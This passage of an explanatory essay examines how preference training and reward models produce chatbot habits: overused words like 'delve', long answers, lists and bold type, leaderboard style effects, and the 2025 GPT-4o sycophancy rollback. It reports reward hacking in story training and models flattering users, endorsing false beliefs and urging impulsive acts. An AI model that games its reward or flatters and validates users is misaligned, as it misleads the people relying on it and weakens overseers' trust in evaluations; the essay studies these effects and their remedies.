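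The largest increase, 84-fold, was for "nuanced", but Base had used it only about once, so the exact multiple means little. "Radar" rose 27-fold because several abstracts were about radar and only Instruct wrote about it. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single word. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base did, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

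Llama's overuse of these words therefore began after pretraining. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that supervised fine-tuning contributes. But their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two, because the Instruct model had gone through both.

Newer evidence suggests that fine-tuning is a more likely cause. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, saved after each stage of training. The base model never chose "serendipity" in about 200 requests to pick a word. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. Preference training then lowered its share to 7%, and RL lowered it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so the model did not simply copy a word that was common in that data.

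Fine-tuning also did the most to make OLMo's answers resemble those of other chatbots. The share that matched the most common answer across models rose from 23% to 54%, although part of the increase came from the base model learning to answer questions. Fine-tuning on other data might have had a different effect, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can narrow or widen the range of a model's answers.

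Choosing "serendipity" when asked for a word is also different from using "underscore" while writing an abstract, and two smaller models given the same test never chose "serendipity". Repeating Juzek and Ward's count on each saved version of OLMo would show more directly which stage of training introduces the overused words.

### What the raters preferred

If preference training is responsible, the people who rate answers should favour these words, even if only slightly. Juzek and Ward first tested this in 2024 by asking 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

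For the larger test in 2025, Juzek and Ward scored every word by how much more often Instruct used it than Base. "Underscore", up 2,829%, scored 2.8, while "of", up 2%, scored almost zero. For each of 50 papers, they had Instruct write 500 abstracts from the same keywords, and they added up the word scores in each abstract. They chose 30 pairs of abstracts with similar lengths and the largest differences in score. They dropped every abstract that contained a focal word, because readers had learned to distrust those words, so the test doesn't cover "delve".

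The researchers recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the words that the model overuses 52.4% of the time.

Even a 52.4% preference could matter, since 52.5% would have been enough for the first rise in "goblin", with β at 0.1. On the same assumptions, a 29-fold rise like that of "underscore" would need raters to prefer the word 58% of the time, or three to four rounds of training with the weaker preference. The 52.4% is for a group of words combined, so the preference for any one of them was presumably smaller.

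The statistical evidence for the preference is also weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they cover only 30 pairs and each participant rated many of them. A second analysis allows for differences between pairs and between participants, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. The paper reports this result as highly significant, but the test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.

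The word "nuanced" seemed to count against an abstract. When the higher-scoring abstract in a pair contained it, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison. They suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out, as "delve" had. If so, the choices of raters in 2025 may be poor evidence of what raters preferred in 2022, when they had never seen a chatbot overuse either word.

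Another limitation is that Instruct wrote the two abstracts in each pair separately, so they could differ in sentence structure or in stock patterns such as "not X but Y", and raters may have been responding to those differences. Changing one word in a finished abstract would be a cleaner test, but detecting the effect of a single word might take tens of thousands of ratings.

### Pretraining text and the raters' dialect

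Pretraining text does not seem to be the main reason ChatGPT overuses "delve". Juzek and Ward searched scientific preprints, news, and Wikipedia's articles and discussion pages for the 21 words, and found them far less often than in ChatGPT's abstracts. The Llama comparison supports this, since the base model showed no strong preference for "underscore". Pretraining still determines how often a model uses these words before later training, and Juzek and Ward suspect that it has some influence.

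Another popular explanation is dialect. The journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that "delve" might be more common in the English of the people who rated answers, for example in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the focal words were especially common.

That search could easily have missed a real difference, because most varieties have only about a million words in the corpus. In scientific abstracts from 2020, the four forms of "delve" together occurred about once per million words. At that rate, a variety in which the word was three times as common would have about three examples instead of one. The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States.

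Juzek and Ward offer two other reasons why raters might favour these words. Raters who skim unfamiliar text for low pay may treat scholarly vocabulary as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, and younger speakers may prefer words that are already becoming more common, as nearly all the focal words were. Neither idea has been tested directly. Wu and colleagues, reviewing this research in October 2026, still describe the mechanism as unsettled.

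### Raters' liking for familiar text

Raters may not need to like any particular word. They may just prefer text that sounds familiar, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. For a given prompt, Zhang and colleagues treat the reward for an answer $y$ as a sum of three parts:

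$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the answer's usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a base model (a proxy for how typical it is), and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so the researchers could check whether the more typical one was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so the bias is clearly present in this collection.

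Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

A positive α makes γ greater than 1, so training makes the likelier of two equally useful answers even more likely. If a base model produces one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and γ is 2, the trained model produces it 69% of the time. If γ is large, the model produces only the most typical joke. This is one form of mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's answers to a few.

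The size of γ in practice is less clear. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, then γ for an answer of $L$ tokens is $1+\alpha/(\beta L)$. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for an answer of 100 tokens. In that case, the bias could strongly affect which word a model gives when asked to pick one, but have very little effect on its choice of one verb in an abstract.

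The bigger difficulty is that typicality bias can spread a word only where the base model already prefers it, perhaps inside a stock sentence. Suppose a base model writes "explore" 90% of the time and "delve" 10% of the time where either would fit. With γ at 2, "delve" drops to 1.2%. The bias therefore better explains why chatbots repeat the same few jokes than why Llama's trained version used "underscore" 29 times as often as its base version.

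### People pick up the words

All these comparisons need a sample of human language that chatbots have not influenced, and such samples are becoming harder to find. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses. The study, which was greatly expanded by July 2026, used software to select unscripted conversation, where a speaker can't paste in a chatbot's sentence, and analysed 737,083 hours of it.

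One study estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release and that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes with "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no rise.

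Other words besides "delve" were affected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the evidence was strong for only 13. The increase disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis using false, earlier dates for ChatGPT's release.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business ones. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their expected levels.

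An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

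The random choice of synonym makes this good evidence of cause and effect, but only over a few minutes and for everyday words. People may be slower to adopt "delve", which sounds out of place in most conversations.

This affects the estimates for scientific papers. The expected 33% for "these" in December 2025 is based on the assumption that authors' own habits followed the earlier trend. If authors had picked up the word from chatbots and would now use it unaided in 36% of abstracts, the lower bound on model use would fall from 25% to 22%. If they had started avoiding it and would use it in only 30%, the bound would rise to 29%. Holzwarth and colleagues recognize both possibilities and do not know which is stronger, but expect changes in people's own writing to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by models.

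### Which of these words remain

The evidence that chatbots overuse "delve" comes mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yakura and colleagues also had newer models edit texts written by people, and found that the preference was much weaker in GPT-5, released in 2025. They report that later GPT models removed "delve" while editing, which pushed its use below the human rate. They attribute the change to OpenAI reacting to publicity about the word, but they can't tell from their measurements whether it was a deliberate correction or a side effect of new training data.

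Many of the less famous words lasted longer. Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of the 379 style words from 2024 were still more common in 2025 abstracts than in those from before ChatGPT. Some of the people who wrote the 2025 abstracts may have used older models or picked up the words themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about the models of 2025.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of the 21 focal words for the models of late 2026. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of any verbal habit in the newest releases.

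## Long answers, lists, bold type and emoji

A reward can favour the look of an answer as easily as its words. Many chatbots answer simple questions with headings, bullet points and bold phrases. Some answers need this formatting, as a recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps. It counts as a tic only where the answer would be as good without it. Habits of length and formatting also spread more easily in training than a favourite word does, because almost any answer can be longer or contain a list, while few have a reason to mention goblins, and because adding a list is easier than correcting a mistake.

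Like the overuse of a favourite word, the habit starts with a slight preference among the judges, who choose longer or tidier answers a little more often because they look more thorough. The reward model and then RL magnify that preference, so the model gives such answers even when the same judges would have preferred two plain sentences.

### How much of the improvement was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured each of these steps. In WebGPT, one of their three datasets, people comparing answers to general questions had only a weak preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But when the reward model trained on this data scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. After RL, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

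To check whether RL had improved answers in ways other than making them longer, the researchers grouped answers from before and after RL by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the rewards within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained within groups, though this figure is rough because few answers from before and after RL had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

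The share was 27% on a set of conversations with machine-made preferences and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answers were already close to the maximum length before RL began.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The formula gives an answer the full reward when its length equals the target $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. On that dataset, AI judges standing in for human raters preferred the model trained with the formula to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the formula did one percentage point better than the reward model.

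Length alone does not explain these wins. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained with the formula, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty pushed the model towards more descriptive answers by discouraging padding, since repetitive text would have moved it far from its reference. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that judges reward any long answer than that the reward models were poor, since training with them achieved little more than training on a word count.

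### How few examples it takes

Other features of presentation have a similar effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that contained bold type, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative tone. They removed one feature from each answer and had a judge choose between the two versions. Ties counted as half a win, so a judge with no preference would favor each version close to 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo favored the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emoji 87% and the one with a list 76%.

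In records of human votes, winning answers also had more bold type and lists than losing ones. This preference was usually weaker than GPT-4's, and unlike GPT-4, people did not favor emoji or links.

The researchers tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example with bold type or lists from a public collection of at most 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which only the winning answer had such formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward model scored the formatted version of an answer higher.

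| Biased pairs added | Bold type | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, about 100 pairs at most, was enough to create a clear preference for lists. A model would probably learn the preference more slowly from natural data, because natural answers differ in many ways at once, while the added pairs differed only in format.

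Zhang and colleagues next trained chatbots using the biased reward models. A chatbot trained on one batch of its own answers, scored in advance, used more bold type and lists than before. The increase was much larger when it wrote new answers in each of three rounds. One batch from 60,000 prompts had about the same effect as the first round, which used 20,000, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. They also reset the reference model at each round, which was the step that let a bonus multiply a word's odds repeatedly in the earlier single-word calculation.

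### Testing reward models with rewritten answers

Removing bold type leaves the words of an answer unchanged. Removing jargon means rewriting the answer, and a rewrite can change other things too, such as grammar or emphasis. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by rewriting each answer twice:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to strengthen one feature, for example by adding technical terms.
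3. It rewrites the new version to take the feature out again.
4. The reward model scores the two rewritten versions, and the original answer plays no part.

If GPT-4o improves the grammar whenever it rewrites a text, both versions have better grammar and the effect on the scores roughly cancels out. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure is paired with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

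The researchers did this for length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They counted an answer as vague if it made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs.

Let $s'_i$ be the score of the version with the feature in pair $i$, and $s_i$ the score of the version without it. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the version with the feature, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

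$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s'_i>s_i\},\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathbf{1}\{s'_i>s_i\}-h_i\bigr|$$

Skew is how often the reward model scores the version with the feature higher. Ideally, it equals how often people prefer that version, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's.

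On average, the reward models and people disagreed in 39.4% of cases. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. They disagreed least about structure, at 12.6%, and both chose the structured version about nine times in ten.

The 12.6% disagreement rate for structure is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who each picked the structured version 89.5% of the time without reading anything would disagree on 19% of pairs. The same calculation gives a baseline of 49% for jargon, and the actual rate was above 50%, so the reward models' scores did not predict which technical answers people would accept.

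The human verdicts are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The scores were 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy, slightly below the 0.75 that three people would average by choosing at random between two answers. People could also answer "tie", which lowers the score expected from chance, but the majority vote is still a poor standard for these two features. Some of the disagreement over length may come from the voters rather than the reward models.

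The reward models' training data helps explain their preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers, when only one was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, a list would receive a bonus of $\ln(65.5/34.5)$, or about 0.64. Under the formula for a small bonus, with β at 0.1, this would multiply the odds of a list by about 600. A model that used lists in 10% of its answers would then use them in 98.5%. In a real run, answers that a list made worse would lose reward for other reasons, but a preference of about two to one could still cause a lot of overuse.

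The results for jargon show why rewritten pairs are useful. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, yet people chose jargon in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. Technical answers in the training data were likely also better informed, and the reward model likely learned to reward the terminology as well. OpenAI's comparison of goblin answers on the same task could not rule out this kind of error.

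### Retraining on rewritten pairs

The researchers also used rewriting to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs were enough for each feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

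| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, almost entirely because disagreement on vagueness and jargon fell. The intervals for the changes in the other three features include zero, so retraining may not have affected disagreement on those.

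After retraining, the reward models chose the longer version 15 points less often but agreed with people about length hardly more often than before. Retraining had reduced the reward for length in general without making the scores better reflect when an answer needed it. The method makes this likely because the feature being corrected appears in the losing answer of every new pair. Retraining can also overcorrect for features on which people and reward models already agreed, such as structure.

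The corrected reward models scored about the same as before on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with them, so their results do not show how much a chatbot's answers would change.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Votes on pairs of answers are also used to rank finished models, and the same preferences distort the ranking. In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above several larger models on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed this partly to GPT-4o mini's "distinctive list-and-line-breaks-style" and partly to Claude's tendency to refuse requests.

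LMSYS, the research group behind the site, responded with an adjusted ranking, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The ordinary ranking uses the same formula as a reward model, with a strength $q$ for each chatbot in place of a score for each answer. The adjusted version adds a term for each feature of style:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\Bigl(q_A-q_B+\sum_k w_k z_k\Bigr),\qquad z_k=\mathrm{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

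Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, such as its number of tokens or list items. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, since 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Normalizing puts the features on a common scale. The same calculation estimates the strengths and the weights $w_k$ from the votes. The weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type.

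Suppose that A answers with 600 tokens and 6 list items, and B with 400 tokens and 2 list items, and that they use the same number of headers and bold phrases. The relative differences are 200/1,000 = 0.2 for length and 4/8 = 0.5 for lists. Suppose also that such differences typically average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.25 for length and 0.5 for lists. (These two figures are invented.) Dividing by them gives $z$ values of 0.8 and 1, so the contribution of style is

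$$0.249\times0.8+0.031\times1\approx0.230$$

If the two models were equally strong, A would still win 55.7% of the votes. Suppose A actually wins 60%. The log-odds of a win are then $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.405$, of which style accounts for 0.230. The remaining 0.175 is the estimated difference in strength. With answers of equal length and format, A would win 54.4% of the votes. On the usual leaderboard scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 30.

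Calculating the weights requires votes on many models whose answers differ in length by varying amounts. With only two models, if A's answers were always longer than B's by the same proportion, nobody could tell whether A won because of the length or the content of its answers.

With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length mattered most. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

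The adjusted ranking may still be wrong. Nobody assigned the lengths at random, and an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, which is a good reason to vote for it. The adjustment then removes some of the credit for that explanation along with the credit for padding. It also covers only the features someone chose to count. Arena later added emoji and tone to its adjustment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a style adjustment for a rival leaderboard.

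### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers can take advantage of such votes. In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard, by then renamed LMArena. The announcement, which Willison reproduced, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

After questions from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a policy change. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the existing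 rules did not explicitly forbid customized versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name on the site.

LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality".

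The two versions make a useful comparison because they came from the same developer at the same time, but Meta did not explain what the tuning involved. The experimental version may have been better at conversation in ways unrelated to emoji. Arena's extended adjustment provides some evidence on this. Arena counted the emoji in each answer and had a Google model classify the answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. When Arena adjusted for emoji and tone as well as length and formatting, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

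Style therefore seems to account for part of Maverick's high score. Answers with a very positive tone, which can include praise for the user, beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But the adjustment has the same weakness as before, because the cheerful answers may also have been better.

### Machine judges and rubrics

Many developers now use language models as judges in training, which is cheaper than paying people but can replace human biases with the model's. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots and linguistic preferences. A high score from such a judge may also be a poor guide to other qualities, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that machine judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

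One way to make a judge more careful is to give it a rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot and natural dialogue. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) by training Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In the ordinary method, a judge reads a story and the whole rubric, then returns one number between 0 and 1. The reward rose steadily during training, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

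The stories also became more repetitive. A score for repeated sequences of words, on which lower is better, rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58 after it. Some stories had stray tokens in the middle of ordinary sentences. One introduces a character with the words "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by a string of underscores and symbols, apparently where a newspaper's name should be.

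Motwani and colleagues describe both changes as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. But the stray tokens may never have raised the judge's scores. If they had no effect, they could still have spread because they appeared in stories that scored well. Scoring finished stories with and without the tokens would show whether they raised scores. The paper reports neither this test nor how many stories were affected.

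The paper's new method changes the reward in two ways. First, a fixed copy of the original model compares the stories two at a time on a single criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the seven others written for the same prompt. Second, training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13, and the newest always gets half the weight.

The researchers found the timing by training on one criterion at a time. Stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

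With the new method, the repetition score fell to 7.52, about a third below the original model's. In 70.5% of comparisons, professional annotators preferred the new stories to the original model's, so the judge's judgments reflected something people also valued. The paper gives one repetition score per model and does not report how much it varies between runs.

It also gives no repetition scores for the two changes separately, but it does report their separate effects on quality. On FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 compares stories, ordinary rubric training won 57.5% of contests against the original model. The win rate was 55.7% with only the gradual criteria added, 69.6% with only the paired comparisons added, and 73.9% with both. For fiction, at least, most of the improvement came from the paired comparisons.

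### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for long answers is to subtract points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward did not rise during training on two of their three datasets. On the third, the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but these answers won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary RL.

A gentler method is to triple the KL penalty, which cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120. The shorter answers won 45% of comparisons. However, a stronger penalty limits every change, including the wanted ones. When Motwani and colleagues added a KL penalty to their own method, its win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, which erased almost all of the improvement.

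Another approach is to change the data so that long answers win no more often than short ones. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's preference for length, but the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The method worked well on the Stack Exchange questions, where answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and beat those from ordinary RL in 57% of comparisons. How well it works seems to depend on whether the reward model can learn anything besides length from the data.

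Deleting examples wastes more data. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of their pairs to remove every answer with bold type or a list, and the resulting reward model did worse on RewardBench.

They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, $r_A$ for quality and $r_D$ for format. The model is trained so that the sum of the scores predicts which answer wins. An extra training term pushes the correlation between $r_A$ and the number of bold words or list items towards zero, and maximizes the same correlation for $r_D$. A developer can then train a chatbot with the quality score alone. In their best version, the preference for bold type fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss on RewardBench.

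This method needs a way to count each feature, which is easy for bold type but hard for vagueness. It can also remove preferences that people really have, such as the preference for structured answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Correcting one bias can also leave another in place or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases other than format. Its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%.

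Comparing stories in pairs takes more computing time than scoring them separately. Eight stories need eight separate judgements but 28 paired comparisons, or 364 if each pair is compared on all 13 criteria. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of stories, although Motwani and colleagues suggest that a tournament could recover much of the same information with fewer.

Paired comparisons do not remove a preference for formatting, either. GPT-4 Turbo was comparing pairs when it chose bold type 89.5% of the time. The three commercial chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges also compared pairs, and they differed from people most over length and vagueness. Comparing pairs does, however, keep the average reward in each group at one half, so scores cannot all rise until they no longer distinguish good stories from bad ones.

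That advantage is smaller when the criteria are easy to check. Motwani and colleagues repeated their experiment on medical questions, with criteria such as whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment. The gradual rubric improved the model's results by 13.4% with ordinary scores and by 14.6% when paired comparisons were added.

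## Praise and validation in GPT-4o

Leaderboard votes influence training indirectly, through developers who want a better rank, but in April 2025 OpenAI used its customers' reactions directly as a reward signal for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them noticeably more, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, OpenAI called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI added on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

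### How the rewards changed

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

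A new signal can have this effect even if the total reward still counts against flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.3 points above. If the thumbs signal gets a share $w$ of the total weight, the net bonus for flattery is

$$\delta=-0.2(1-w)+0.3w=0.5w-0.2$$

With β at 0.1 and a reference model that flatters in 10% of its answers, the earlier formula for a small bonus gives these results:

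| Weight on thumbs signal | Net bonus | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 1.5% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 6.3% |
| 50% | +0.05 | 15.5% |

The numbers in this example are invented, because OpenAI published neither its weights nor its scores. If the new signal has a weight of 30%, the combined reward still penalizes flattery, but the model flatters four times as often as it would without the signal. Several small changes could together produce the same increase, because their effects on the reward for flattery add up.

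*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In its second, more cautious account, OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, and that the update's other changes may also have contributed. Withdrawing the update undid all the changes at once, so it could not show how much each one contributed.

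### The tests before release

The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Results were generally good in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

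Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before its release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because their metrics also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A model trained to earn approval was likely to do well on them whether or not its advice had improved. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on user ratings.

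OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage, but like Codex's ban on goblins, the new prompt could only suppress the behaviour. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of default personalities, which later included one called Nerdy.

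### Compliments and bad judgement

The update made GPT-4o give more routine compliments and reassurance. It also worsened the model's judgement, making it more likely to agree with something false or encourage something harmful. Counting phrases such as "great question" measures only the compliments and reassurance.

Suppose 1,000 users each state a mistaken belief, and the model opens 300 answers with a compliment and endorses the mistake in 100. An instruction that bans compliments could eliminate all 300 without reducing the number of endorsements. A developer who tracked only the compliments would think the problem was gone.

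Some validation contains no compliment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". The reply validates what the user did but contradicts the user's statement, so a test for agreement with explicit claims would miss it too.

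Researchers can measure a model's agreement with false beliefs by asking it questions with known answers in two versions, one plain ("What is the capital of France?") and one that adds a wrong opinion ("I think the answer is London"). If the model makes more errors on the second version, the user's opinion has influenced it. Personal advice rarely has a known answer, so testing it requires another standard, such as other people's judgement.

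### Training a warmer manner

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a developer can make a model friendlier without changing what it tells people. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal wording and validation, and told it to keep each answer's meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

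They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models' error rates were higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which presumably comes from the models and questions with the largest increases.

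Agreement with users explains only part of the 11-point increase in errors, because about two thirds of it also appeared on plain questions, where the user had given no opinion to agree with. The largest increase on plain questions, 8.6 points, was in medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that models learn the two habits together. This explanation fits the errors on false beliefs better than those on medical questions.

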